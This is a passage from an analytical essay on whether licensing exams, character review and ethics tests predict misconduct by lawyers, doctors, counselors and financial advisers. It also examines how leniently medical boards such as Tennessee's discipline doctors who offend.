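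There is good evidence that lawyers with weaker exam records face more discipline, but there are several possible reasons. Graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work alone or in small firms, where a lawyer without office staff can easily miss a deadline or forget to return a call. Levin's study in Connecticut used individual records, and failing the bar exam no longer predicted discipline once the researchers accounted for grades and law school rank. Anderson and Muller reply that grades and bar scores are so closely related that adjusting for one hides the effect of the other. That may be right, but it also means that the exam adds little to what a lawyer's grades already show.

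In *144 is not the answer*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Patton (2017) stressed that Anderson and Muller had conceded they hadn't proved causation. Proof of causation matters less for a screening test, which only has to predict misconduct. If low scorers get into more trouble for any reason, admitting more of them will probably lead to more cases.

More importantly, many low scorers eventually become lawyers anyway. Nearly 90 percent of 2017 graduates of accredited law schools passed a bar exam within two years, and most states don't limit the number of attempts. Lowering the passing score would therefore admit some people who would otherwise never practice, but it would spare many others a second or third attempt. The predicted discipline rates at scores of 1330 and 1350 don't distinguish between these two groups.

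*Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared bar exam passing scores with disciplinary statistics in up to 48 jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018. It found no relationship between a higher passing score and the number of complaints, charges or sanctions. But states differ so much in how they handle complaints that a modest effect would be hard to see. Delaware and Louisiana both require every lawyer to pass their bar exams, yet clients filed 4.2 complaints a year per 100 lawyers in Delaware and 13.0 in Louisiana.

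### Required training for counselors

States also differ in how much education and supervised experience they require. *Ethical Accountability of Licensed Professional Counselors* (Doolan, 2018), a doctoral dissertation, compared these requirements with the violations and penalties that state counseling boards recorded. Most of the requirements had no significant association with fewer violations. The only significant result was that states requiring a degree from a program with a particular national accreditation had more violations and more disciplinary actions.

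Accredited programs are unlikely to make counselors less ethical. States that set stricter entry rules may also investigate more complaints, and a board that investigates more will find more violations even if its counselors behave no worse than those elsewhere. Doolan's data cover at most fifty states, which is too few to determine whether this happened.

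## Can boards test for ethics or screen for character?

Scores on competence exams predict discipline only weakly, and most of those exams don't cover honesty. Boards can address honesty more directly by reviewing applicants' past conduct or testing them on ethics, and many do both.

### Behavior in medical school

Medical schools keep written comments on whether students turn up, follow through and accept correction. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005) used these files to find out whether doctors who were later disciplined had already behaved unprofessionally as students. They compared 235 graduates of three medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 graduates of the same schools and roughly the same years who had no disciplinary record. Researchers who didn't know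 which doctors had been disciplined collected the negative comments about professional behavior, leaving out trivial ones, and rated their severity.

The files showed unprofessional behavior by 39.1 percent of the disciplined doctors and 19.2 percent of the others. After adjustment for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses, the odds ratio was 3.0 (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8), where 1 would mean no difference. Papadakis and colleagues also calculated an attributable risk of 26 percent, which is the share of disciplined doctors whose files showed unprofessional behavior multiplied by the part of their risk that exceeds other doctors' risk: 0.391 × (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.26. If whatever led to that behavior also caused the later disciplinary actions, removing it would prevent about a quarter of them. The attributable risk was 7 percent for failed courses in the first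 two years and 1 percent for low admission test scores.

Repeated irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic or failing to follow up on a patient's care, predicted discipline better than any other behavior, including dishonesty. Twenty of the 235 disciplined doctors had at least three comments of this kind, compared with four of the 469 others. The adjusted odds ratio was 8.5, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 40. Resistance to criticism was the next strongest predictor.

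The boards' reasons for acting were just as mixed. Papadakis and colleagues classed at least 74 percent of the violations as unprofessional behavior, but that category included negligence, poor record-keeping and drug or alcohol use. Fraud and improper billing made up 3 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that boards more often discipline doctors who were unreliable as students, but it provides very little evidence about which students will cheat an insurer.

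Other studies support this finding. Papadakis, Hodgson and colleagues (2004), in *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action*, had already compared 68 graduates of the University of California, San Francisco, whom California's board had disciplined, with 196 whom it had not. Serious negative comments appeared in the files of 38 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second. The later study excluded these disciplined doctors, so the close match doesn't come from counting the same people twice. Krupat, Dienstag and Padrino (2020), in *Do professionalism lapses in medical school predict problems in residency*, started instead with students who had appeared before their schools' review boards over their conduct. Those students later needed more remediation or counseling during residency than matched classmates, and were more likely to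 face lawsuits or sanctions in practice.

### Why the warning signs make a poor entry filter

The 2005 study can't show how many badly behaved students are later disciplined, as LeBlanc (2007) rightly noted in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, because that depends on the base rate, the share of all graduates whom boards discipline. LeBlanc also warned against concluding that badly behaved students are three times as likely to face discipline. That warning is too strict, because an odds ratio is the same in both directions and, for rare events, is close to a ratio of risks.

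At a base rate of 1 percent, 10 of every 1,000 graduates will face discipline. The 1 percent rate is close to the one in San Francisco, where California's board disciplined 70 of about 6,330 graduates over eleven years. If the medical board refuses a license to everyone with a bad student file, it will reject 38 percent of those 10, or about 4 people, and 19 percent of the other 990, or about 188. It will turn away about 192 graduates in total and still license about 6 who will later be disciplined.

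The association still holds in these numbers, since about 2 percent of the graduates with bad files will face discipline, compared with 0.8 percent of the rest. The filter fails because graduates who will never be disciplined outnumber those who will by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them produces many mistakes.

A base rate of 1 percent may be too low for a whole career. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of physicians who face board discipline at about 0.5 percent a year. But even with a base rate of 5 percent, the board would reject about 200 graduates, of whom only 19 would have faced discipline.

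A stricter filter wrongly rejects fewer students but also catches fewer future offenders. If 10 in every 1,000 students would later face discipline, and the board rejected only those with at least three comments about irresponsibility, it would turn away about 9 students. One of them would have faced discipline, and the other 9 future offenders would get through.

The same warning signs can justify a milder response, such as monitoring, because a graduate who is wrongly monitored loses some time and perhaps some pride rather than a career. At San Francisco, a student with poor marks for professional behavior works with the school to correct the problem. A repeated pattern leads to academic probation and a mention in the dean's letter to hospitals. If extra supervision cost $2,000 for each of the 192 students and prevented two of the four disciplinary cases, the price would be $192,000 per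 case. That could be worth paying for the worst offenders, since McIntosh and colleagues cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors in which 97 percent involved repeated acts. But it is generous to assume that supervision would prevent half the cases. Papadakis, Hodgson and colleagues didn't test whether correcting students' behavior lowers their later risk, and they cautioned that the label "problem student" could itself do harm.

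### Character review for lawyers

Bar authorities try to screen applicants by their past behavior. Every state and the District of Columbia reviews the character of people who apply to practice law. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) describes a long questionnaire that applicants must support with criminal, credit and driving records and character references. Applicants whose files raise doubts may have to attend a hearing.

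The character requirement for lawyers is older than the United States, but systematic inquiries began in the late nineteenth century. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode, cited by Levin, found that the first push for stricter scrutiny was a response to an influx of Eastern European immigrants, whom established lawyers saw as a threat to the profession's standing. Ethnic prejudice in the 1920s and competition for work during the Depression brought further calls for tighter screening. Bar authorities later used character review to exclude suspected Communists and conscientious objectors, and they subjected some applicants to longer inquiries because they were gay or lived with an unmarried partner. This history shows how easily a vague standard lets examiners reject people they merely disapprove of, though it doesn't prove that the review can't detect dishonesty.

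Outright rejection is rare. Rhode found that bar authorities turned down about 0.2 percent of applicants in the 1980s, and later state figures that Levin collected range from 0.14 to 1 percent. Even these rejections are often temporary. Ohio turned down 47 applicants on character grounds between 1993 and 2005 but barred only 12 of them from reapplying.

Rhode argued that character review comes "both too early and too late." It is too early because applicants have not yet faced the pressures of practice. Levin adds that the lawyers who most often face discipline are middle-aged men, many of whom report depression, drinking, or family or money troubles that began long after they joined the bar. The review is too late because applicants have already spent three years and often more than $100,000 on law school, which makes examiners reluctant to refuse them.

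The most careful test of whether the review predicts discipline is Levin, Zozula and Siegelman's *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), which compared the application files of 1,343 lawyers admitted in Connecticut between 1989 and 1992 with their later disciplinary records. By 2009, the state had disciplined about 2.4 percent of everyone admitted in those years. The grievances that led to discipline were filed, on average, almost eleven years after admission.

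Some answers on the application did predict discipline. Delinquent credit accounts appeared in the files of 23.8 percent of the lawyers who later faced discipline and 7.2 percent of those who didn't. Suspended driver's licenses were also more than twice as common among the disciplined lawyers. But when the researchers combined all the information in a statistical model, the estimated chance of discipline was above 50 percent for only 2 of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find.

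That test is too strict, because almost nobody has a 50 percent risk of a rare event. A fairer test is whether the model can identify a group whose risk is high enough to act on. The Law School Admission Council's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, a summary of the same research, points out that even a factor that doubles the risk raises it only to about 5 percent. A regulator seems unlikely to deny someone a license over a 5 percent risk.

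The table applies the earlier calculation to both professions, using a base rate of 1 percent for doctors and 2.4 percent for lawyers.

| Reason for rejection | Applicants rejected per 1,000 | Future offenders rejected | Future offenders admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: unprofessional behavior as a student | 192 | 4 | 6 |
| Doctors: repeated irresponsibility as a student | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Lawyers: delinquent credit accounts | 76 | 6 | 18 |
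| Lawyers: criminal conviction | 22 | 1 | 23 |

Delinquent credit may reflect a less wealthy background rather than bad character. Such a background makes a lawyer more likely to attend a lower-ranked law school and work alone or in a small firm. Levin reports that solo and small-firm lawyers receive over 90 percent of all discipline, although they make up less than half of the profession.

One important gap in the Connecticut results is that the files were incomplete. None mentioned discipline for academic misconduct, although 45 percent of law students in a 2006 survey admitted to having cheated in the previous year. The study shows how little bar examiners can predict from what applicants tell them, but a full history might predict more.

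The other gap is that nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have behaved as lawyers. Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, largely because he had dedicated himself to inciting racial hatred. He later received a 40-year sentence for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. The refusal looks wise in hindsight, though Levin notes that nobody can know what he would have done if admitted. Character review may also discourage some dishonest people from applying to law school, along with others who would have made good lawyers.

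Florida admits some applicants on conditions and monitors them instead of rejecting them, usually because of addiction or mental health problems. Of 44 lawyers admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, 10 later faced discipline. That rate of 23 percent is far above Connecticut's 2.4 percent, which suggests that examiners can sometimes recognize a high-risk group. However, the state was watching these lawyers more closely than others, and it disciplined some for missing a drug test rather than for mistreating a client.

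### Criminal records

*Hawker* left open whether people with convictions make worse practitioners, and the Connecticut study provides some evidence for lawyers. Among those who later faced discipline, 5.6 percent had reported a criminal conviction when they applied, compared with 2.1 percent of the others. After adjustment for other factors, a conviction raised the risk of discipline by about 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without adjustment, about 6 percent of applicants with a conviction would later face discipline.

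These figures are a weak basis for a ban, but they don't show that convictions are irrelevant. Connecticut relied mainly on applicants to report their own records, and some may have believed they could leave out juvenile or expunged offenses. The figures also group very different crimes together. A conviction for embezzling from an employer is probably a better guide to how someone will treat clients' money than a conviction for a bar fight at 19, but the study had too few cases to compare such offenses.

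A blanket ban also does harm beyond wrongly rejecting applicants. Levin notes that black and Hispanic people and the poor often fare worse in the criminal justice system, so a ban on people with convictions passes those disparities on to the profession. It may deter people from applying even where the board would have admitted them.

Since the mid-2010s, many states have narrowed these bans for licensed occupations. California's Assembly Bill 2138, passed in 2018, is typical. It generally prevents the boards it covers from refusing an applicant over a conviction unless the offense was substantially related to the work and less than seven years old, with exceptions for serious felonies. Some states also let people ask a board whether their record would disqualify them before they pay for training, which addresses Rhode's complaint that applicants find out too late. The reforms also largely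 meet Justice Harlan's objection in *Hawker* to lifelong bans for any felony.

These limits make the most sense for people entering an occupation. A board has better evidence when a practitioner has already broken the law in a way that bears on the work. *Convicted Atty Lacks Moral Fitness, Ethics Panel Says* (DeRosa, 2025) reports that Connecticut's grievance committee found that an attorney with a ten-year-old conviction for filing false tax returns lacked the moral character to return to practice. Whether ten years is long enough is debatable, but the offense involved dishonesty, which is relevant to legal work.

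### What a written ethics test can measure

A written test can measure whether people know the rules and can recognize an ethical problem. Both matter, because some rules are not obvious. For instance, an investment adviser might not know when the law allows advisers to take possession of a client's money. But a test can't measure whether people will follow the rules when doing so is against their interests. An adviser who forges client signatures knows that forgery is wrong and will say so on an exam.

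Situational judgment tests are meant to get closer to real behavior by describing a realistic problem, such as a junior doctor who smells alcohol on a senior colleague's breath, and asking the candidate to rank several responses. Some medical schools use them in admissions. They can reveal tact and practical sense that a question about the rules would miss, but candidates still only have to recognize the response that the examiners prefer. Researchers have mostly checked these tests against grades and supervisors' ratings, which are not good measures of what someone does unsupervised.

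Personality tests have a similar weakness, because license applicants have an incentive to answer as a conscientious person would. Levin does cite research in which low conscientiousness was the best predictor of theft and rule-breaking at work, and in which some personality measures predicted misconduct by police officers.

Even a much better test would have a base rate problem, because few candidates will ever face discipline. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates will, and the lowest-scoring tenth on an ethics test includes 3 of them, three times as many as expected by chance. Failing that tenth would exclude those 3 along with 97 people who would not have been disciplined.

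### A securities exam with fewer ethics questions

An ethics exam might still do some good by changing the people who pass it. The management writer Peter Drucker thought business ethics courses existed "largely for the sake of appearances". For a long time there was little data on either side, until a change to an American securities exam provided some.

The Series 66 exam is one route to becoming a registered investment adviser. Before 2010, 80 percent of its questions covered rules and ethics, and 20 percent covered technical material such as investment products and market theory. In 2010 the split became 50-50. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more questions on rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely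 to commit misconduct. Comparing advisers within the same firm rules out some simple explanations for this difference, such as a dishonest firm hiring mostly from one group.

The absolute effect is probably small. About 8 percent of financial representatives and advisers had any misconduct on their records, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020). If 10 in 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, 7.5 in 1,000 who passed the older exam would do so. That is a worthwhile benefit from changing 30 percent of an exam, since the change excludes nobody who could pass either version.

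Better knowledge of the rules may explain part of the result. The recorded misconduct ranges from failing to explain a risk to theft, and people who have studied the disclosure rules are less likely to break them by accident. But Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?*, an account from MIT's business school, that the difference also appeared for fraud and theft, which advisers know are wrong without studying for an exam. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that the exam affects what advisers consider acceptable as well as what they know.

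They also looked at how advisers responded to misconduct around them. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave the bank. Across the industry, advisers with more ethics training tended to leave firms before scandals became public. This reflects well on the advisers, but it also means a dishonest firm's clients lose the people most likely to treat them well.

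The exam mattered most for the least experienced advisers and had little or no effect on those who already had misconduct on their records as financial representatives. Walsh adds that it often made no difference at firms where misconduct was common. Advisers with a record are also the most likely to offend again, so an ethics exam mainly improves the conduct of people who were already a fairly low risk.

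The study has other limits. People who passed before 2010 entered the job at a different time from those who passed later, so their careers could still differ even when they worked for the same firm in the same year. Kowaleski and colleagues accounted for experience and argued that the results don't just reflect different people choosing or passing each version, but no one was randomly assigned to an exam. They also compared more ethics content with less, so they couldn't show what would happen without any ethics exam. The extra technical questions may have had benefits of their own, and Sutherland notes that the study did not assess whether advisers who passed the newer exam gave clients better recommendations.

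### Accountants who cheated on ethics tests

An ethics exam can't do even this much if people don't study for it. Most states require applicants for an accounting license to pass an ethics exam, and licensed accountants must keep passing tests on continuing education courses. In June 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main federal regulator of American financial markets, announced that Ernst & Young would pay a $100 million penalty, the SEC's largest against an audit firm. According to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty* (2022), the firm admitted that a significant number of its auditors had cheated on ethics exams for the license and on continuing education courses over several years.

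The auditors mostly shared answer keys. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports that 49 of them sent or received keys to the licensing ethics exams between 2017 and 2021, and that hundreds of others cheated on continuing education courses, including some on ethics. When the SEC asked about cheating, Ernst & Young gave the impression that it had no current problem, a day after an employee had told a manager about emailed exam answers. The firm then investigated and confirmed the cheating, but still did not correct its answer. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, dissented because she doubted that the firm had a legal duty to correct it, but she agreed that cheating on the ethics exams was "particularly troubling."

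Forty-nine people are a small part of a firm that size, and nobody knows how many would have cheated if the exam had been supervised. Some may have seen the exam as paperwork and shared answers to save time. That would make the cheating less sinister, but it would also mean they skipped the material that was supposed to influence them.

Later cases suggest that the problem extends well beyond one firm, though they mostly involve firms' own training tests rather than state exams. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sanctioned nine firms for exam cheating between 2021 and April 2024, according to the trade publication WTTL. In June 2025, it announced fines totaling $8.5 million against the Dutch branches of Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young for cheating that involved hundreds of people at each firm (PCAOB,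 2025). Partners were among them, and the test subjects included professional integrity, according to CFO Dive.

Supervised exams would stop most answer sharing, but they wouldn't change what staff learn from the people they work for. In April 2024, the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch branch $25 million after five years of widespread cheating, and sanctioned its former head of assurance for contributing directly to the violations (PCAOB, 2024). The firm had also misled investigators about what it knew. Its chief executive learned that the firm's statements were inaccurate but told nobody until a second whistleblower came forward months later.

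## What do medical boards do about misconduct?

Boards can't reliably predict which applicants will cheat or abuse the people they serve, so licensing has to protect against misconduct mainly by removing practitioners who have already done wrong. The best evidence on how well this works comes from medical boards, because researchers have studied them more than other licensing boards.

### From complaint to hearing

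A case usually starts with a complaint, which anyone can file, including people who were never the doctor's patients. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) describes what typically happens next. A doctor who advises the board reads the complaint and gives an opinion on whether it describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect patient charts, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. An adviser from the profession, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, then decides whether the case should continue.

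If the board acts on a complaint, its attorney sends the doctor one of two letters. A letter of warning closes the case without restricting the license or becoming public. A letter of formal charges usually leads to negotiation over a penalty, and the board nearly always approves the result. Cases that don't settle go to a hearing, which resembles a trial. In most states, the board or a few of its members decide what happened, whether it broke the rules and what the penalty should be. Other states have an administrative law judge hear the case first, but the board can reject the judge's recommendation. A doctor who loses can appeal to a state court, which may overturn the penalty but can't increase it.

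Most complaints never lead to formal charges. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a 2020 state audit of Georgia's medical board, in which about 2 percent of complaints led to public discipline and eight times as many, about 16 percent, led to a private letter. The other 82 percent led to neither, and many of those complaints were probably mistaken or trivial. The private letters are more worrying, because the board took those complaints seriously enough to write to the doctor, but future patients have no way to find out.

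Older figures from elsewhere are similar. Sawicki (2010), in *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline*, cites a study in which 2.5 percent of public complaints led to formal discipline. She also cites a newspaper investigation which found that the District of Columbia's board received about 318 complaints between 1999 and 2004 and disciplined four of the doctors.

McIntosh and colleagues report that boards nationally discipline about 0.5 percent of physicians a year and put severe actions at 0.1 percent. Their wording is ambiguous, but they almost certainly mean 0.1 percent of all physicians, since 0.1 percent of disciplined physicians would be only about five people in a country with roughly a million physicians. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 2.9 serious actions per 1,000 physicians in 2007, probably because it defined "serious" more broadly.

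A low rate of discipline doesn't prove that boards are lenient. Sawicki notes that about 0.3 percent of Americans are convicted of a felony each year, and few people treat that figure alone as proof that prosecutors are failing. A better test is how boards treat doctors whom someone else has already found at fault. Public Citizen found that more than half of the doctors disciplined by their hospitals faced no later board sanction. In another of its studies, a doctor with ten malpractice payouts had only a one-in-three chance of board discipline. Payouts are a rough guide to bad practice, since doctors sometimes settle weak claims, but ten payouts should at least prompt an investigation.

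### Michael LaPaglia

The doctor who sold prescriptions out of a car, whom Allensworth described to Mounk, was Michael LaPaglia of Tennessee. In 2014, he pleaded no contest to state charges of dealing prescription drugs and marijuana from his home. The Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners put him on probation but let him keep practicing. He had to give up his authority to prescribe controlled substances and attend drug treatment, since he was apparently addicted to sedatives himself.

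While on probation, LaPaglia started a business called L&B Healthcare with another doctor. It had no office, only a prescription pad with LaPaglia's phone number and his partner's name and federal prescribing number. When the forms his partner had signed in advance ran out, LaPaglia forged the signature. In October 2018, he pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, drug trafficking and health care fraud. The board suspended his license in January 2019 and held a hearing that July to decide whether he could have it back.

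The three panel members, two of them practicing doctors, knew that LaPaglia had been convicted twice. He admitted the basic facts but said he had been trying to help patients, and emphasized his own recovery from addiction. The lawyer prosecuting the case told the panel only that LaPaglia had done "something that was dumb." Stephen Loyd, a doctor on his second day as a board member, led the deliberations and said he had seen "someone who has a good heart." The panel reinstated LaPaglia's license with restrictions no tighter than the ones he had already evaded.

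The panel didn't hear about two earlier episodes, both in public records. In 2002, North Carolina's board charged him after his supervisors reported an inappropriate personal relationship with a hospitalized 16-year-old. He didn't respond, and his license there lapsed. In 2010, while working in an emergency room, he medically paralyzed suspects so that police could have them searched for drugs without a warrant or consent. A federal appeals court held that one of these searches was unreasonable enough to "shock the conscience."

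Allensworth told the podcast Freakonomics Radio that LaPaglia went on to sell $50 notes during the pandemic stating that people who had tested positive for Covid didn't have it. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for the earlier crimes. The board then revoked his license, but its order gave him a way to regain it. Allensworth was sure that the board would have done nothing without the federal case and the publicity, some of which came from her own article about him. Her claim can't be proved, but the board had already let him return once when it knew about the federal conviction.

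### Strict about entry, lenient about misconduct

Allensworth tells LaPaglia's story in *The Licensing Racket* (2025). For the book, she spent four years attending meetings of Tennessee's licensing boards and interviewing more than 180 people across 28 professions. She concluded that boards are too strict about who may enter an occupation and too lenient with members who abuse their position.

One of her examples of strictness is the license for alcohol and drug abuse counselors. It was meant to be fairly easy to get, so that more people could find treatment, but counselors wanted the same standing as other therapists and the requirements kept rising. Her example of leniency comes from the first board meeting she attended, where a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with eleven patients got his license back. Members spent most of the hearing discussing how to require a chaperone without making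 patients suspicious.

Allensworth attributes both tendencies to self-regulation. Members of an occupation benefit from having fewer competitors, and they easily identify with a colleague in trouble. She doesn't call this corruption. None of the board members in the chaperone case knew the doctor or had anything to gain from his return.

Watching meetings is a good way to learn how boards reason, but it can't show how often they make bad decisions, and an observer is likely to remember the most shocking hearings. Tennessee is only one state, though apparently not an unusual one. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* ranked it 30th of 51 jurisdictions for how well it protects patients. The board's own records also support her account. Allensworth and Gallagher found that between 2016 and 2020 the board let 52 of the 79 doctors it had found to be prescribing improperly keep practicing.

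### Doctors who offend repeatedly

The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* also looked across the country and identified about 2,400 doctors whom boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct. Half were still licensed when the newspaper published its findings in 2016. Georgia's board had let two-thirds of such doctors keep practicing. These totals may include affairs between consenting adults as well as assaults, so they don't show that half of the doctors should have lost their licenses, though a patient could reasonably have expected far fewer to keep them.

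The study of 280 cases that McIntosh and colleagues cite is *Serious Ethical Violations in Medicine* (2019), by James DuBois and colleagues. It covered cases from 2008 to 2016, nearly all of them intentional. Its very high share of repeated acts probably overstates how often misconduct is repeated in general, because repeat offenders are more likely to be caught. A finding more relevant to oversight is that in at least 56 cases (20 percent), someone had already reported the doctor and the report had been ignored.

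In 2010, a nurse told the state of Michigan that the cancer doctor Farid Fata was harming patients with drugs they didn't need. A year later, the state wrote to her that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata had been deliberately telling healthy people that they had cancer and billing for their chemotherapy. He continued until 2013, when his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities stepped in. He is serving a 45-year sentence.

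Doctors whom boards have already punished are also a known risk. In a national study that Allensworth and Gallagher cite, doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe sanction were more than twenty times as likely to be disciplined as doctors with a clean record. Closer monitoring probably explains some of that difference, since a doctor on probation can be disciplined just for breaking its terms. Still, past discipline predicts future discipline far better than exam scores or student files do, and boards already have records of it.

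### Why boards are lenient

Boards depend on complaints, and some patients don't want to complain. LaPaglia's customers got the prescriptions they paid for and had no reason to report him. Patients who have been sexually abused may not want to testify at a public hearing. Many states require doctors to report one another, but they often don't, out of loyalty. Hospitals can avoid reporting doctors by asking them to leave. Three Dallas hospitals did this with Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon who killed or maimed dozens of patients.

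Boards can also fail to act when they know about alleged misconduct. Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that federal agents once arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals in one day for dealing opioids. Most had no disciplinary record, and the boards did nothing about them for meeting after meeting. When she asked why, she heard that anything the accused said to a board could be used against them in court. That is a good reason to postpone a full hearing, but a board can suspend a license in an emergency without the doctor's testimony.

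Doctors on a board may also see misconduct as illness when a prosecutor would see it as crime. In 1980, the American Medical Association proposed four explanations for physician misconduct: the doctor is "dated" (out of touch with current practice), "disabled" by drugs or alcohol, "duped" by patients, or dishonest. The first three call for education or treatment. Allensworth and Gallagher argue that this thinking still leads boards to blame addiction even when there is clear evidence of greed or sexual predation.

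Board members get little training that might correct this. Before LaPaglia's hearing, Loyd had received a two-hour orientation, but nobody had given him a copy of the laws he was supposed to apply or told him which penalties were available. A juror in a minor criminal trial gets more guidance. The laws don't help much either, because many just forbid "unprofessional conduct". Tennessee's medical board has a policy that defines sexual misconduct at length but lets the board impose whatever penalty it thinks necessary to protect the public.

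Cost encourages boards to settle. Most are funded by license fees, which their members pay and have an interest in keeping low. A contested hearing can be slow and expensive, and one in Tennessee took 17 months from opening arguments to deliberations. McIntosh and colleagues describe the case of Philip Leonard, a Texas neurologist whom at least 17 patients accused of sexual misconduct. A jury acquitted him in one criminal case, and another ended in a plea agreement. In 2004, the board barred him from seeing female patients for ten years instead of revoking his license. Its former president said that it couldn't afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid a costly appeal. A male patient later made a similar accusation, and Leonard lost his license in 2018.

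Many board members also worry about leaving patients without a doctor. In The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from Allensworth's book, the obstetrician who had traded drugs for sex says he got his license back because "OBGYNs don't grow on trees." When reporters asked the director of Georgia's board about abusive doctors who had returned to work, he told them to try getting sick in a small town. The doctor shortage is real, and a bad doctor may sometimes be better than none, but one who extorts sex or sells drugs can do more harm than a long drive to another clinic. Boards also contribute to the shortage when they set unnecessarily high entry requirements.

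Finally, boards make little use of the National Practitioner Data Bank. Congress created it in 1986 to record board discipline, hospital discipline and major malpractice payments. Patients can't search it, and boards must pay a fee to do so. Almost half of the medical boards made fewer than 100 searches in 2017, and 13 made none. Only three paid an extra $2 per doctor for automatic alerts. At that price, a board with 20,000 doctors would pay $40,000 a year, much less than hiring an investigator would cost. The alerts would not include anything hospitals had failed to report, but they would make it harder for a doctor to escape a bad record by moving to another state.

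### Where disciplined doctors work

Hospitals and insurers check the Data Bank, so a doctor on probation can keep a license but lose most of the usual places to practice. Private insurers may stop paying for the doctor's services, and hospitals may withdraw permission to treat patients there. In Tennessee, doctors on probation also can't supervise physician assistants or nurse practitioners, which makes them less useful to a group practice. LaPaglia's lawyer told the board in 2019 that "no employer will touch him."

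Employers that struggle to recruit are less selective. The excerpt from Allensworth's book reports that one in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons had a serious disciplinary record, eight times the statewide rate for doctors. In 2021, journalists found that 80 percent of Louisiana's prison doctors had at some point had their licenses restricted or suspended. Veterans' hospitals and the Indian Health Service have also hired disciplined doctors, sometimes against their own rules. A study of Illinois found that a few hospitals had very high shares of disciplined doctors and also treated many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

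Louisiana's board has sometimes sent doctors to such places deliberately. It can restrict a doctor to an "institutional setting", and its director said that disciplined doctors could provide a needed service there under proper supervision. The restriction allowed work in prisons, psychiatric facilities and homes for disabled children, but not in teaching hospitals, where a doctor's colleagues are more likely to notice a problem. The policy would be reasonable if the board chose institutions for how well they supervise doctors.

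Doctors whom no institution will hire can work for themselves and take cash. No hospital committee or insurance auditor checks their work, and low fees give them a reason to rush through as many patients as possible. When boards let disciplined doctors keep their licenses, some of the riskiest end up in solo practice, where Svorny thought the case for licensing was strongest.

Some board members seem to know this. After Tennessee's board reinstated the obstetrician, a member who had voted for him said she wouldn't send her own daughter to him. A doctor on the board reassured her that the obstetrician saw only patients on TennCare, the state's Medicaid program. Wealthier patients have other protections, such as an insurer that has checked the doctor's record. Prisoners can't choose their doctor, so they depend most on a minimum standard, but they are among the people least likely to get it.

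### Misconduct outside the clinic

Sawicki makes nearly the opposite criticism, that boards spend too much effort on bad character and private crimes and too little on poor medical care. One of her examples is Ansar, a doctor at a veterans' hospital in Ohio who stabbed himself during a bitter divorce and told the police that his wife had done it. He withdrew the accusation when he saw they were going to arrest her, but a court convicted him of filing a false report, and the state board suspended his license for six months. Sawicki argues that the criminal law had already dealt with the offense, and that the suspension probably hurt veterans who needed a doctor.

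Sawicki's legal argument starts from *Dent* and later cases, which require a connection between the rules for a license and fitness to do the work, though courts accept very weak connections. She thinks boards should hold themselves to a higher standard, because they have little money and every case about a doctor's private life takes time from one about patients. In data from 1999 to 2008, she found that fewer than 15 percent of disciplinary actions were clearly about clinical competence. In other studies she cites, the share ranged from 19 percent to a third.

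Sawicki's figures don't show that private crimes take up much of the boards' time. Criminal convictions accounted for roughly 10 percent of actions, and in a study of the 1990s, just under a quarter of conviction cases involved neither patients nor the health system. That comes to about 2.5 percent of all discipline. The true share could be higher, because boards often record only "unprofessional conduct" or, after a settlement, no reason at all. Much of what Sawicki counts as nonclinical, such as fraud or sexual misconduct, can still harm patients directly.

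Boards and courts usually defend punishing doctors for private dishonesty by arguing that it predicts how they will treat patients. Washington's supreme court doubted that a doctor who had cheated the government out of $65,000 in taxes could be trusted to be honest with patients. Sawicki replies that little research supports such predictions, and that a statistical link wouldn't be enough to justify punishment. Few people would want boards to punish affairs, even if doctors who had them made more medical errors. The evidence on lawyers in Connecticut supports her doubts about prediction, since a past conviction raised their risk of discipline only slightly. But tax fraud is closer to false billing than an affair is to a surgical error, so it seems reasonable for a board to look at a doctor's bills after tax fraud before deciding whether to restrict the license.

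Sawicki and Allensworth disagree less than they seem to. Sawicki's approach would also have made LaPaglia a priority, because he used his license to commit his crimes. They differ more over who should judge. Sawicki defends boards dominated by doctors, for the usual reason that laypeople would struggle to judge medical care. But if fewer than 15 percent of disciplinary actions clearly concern clinical competence, boards may not need a majority of doctors to decide most of their current disciplinary cases.

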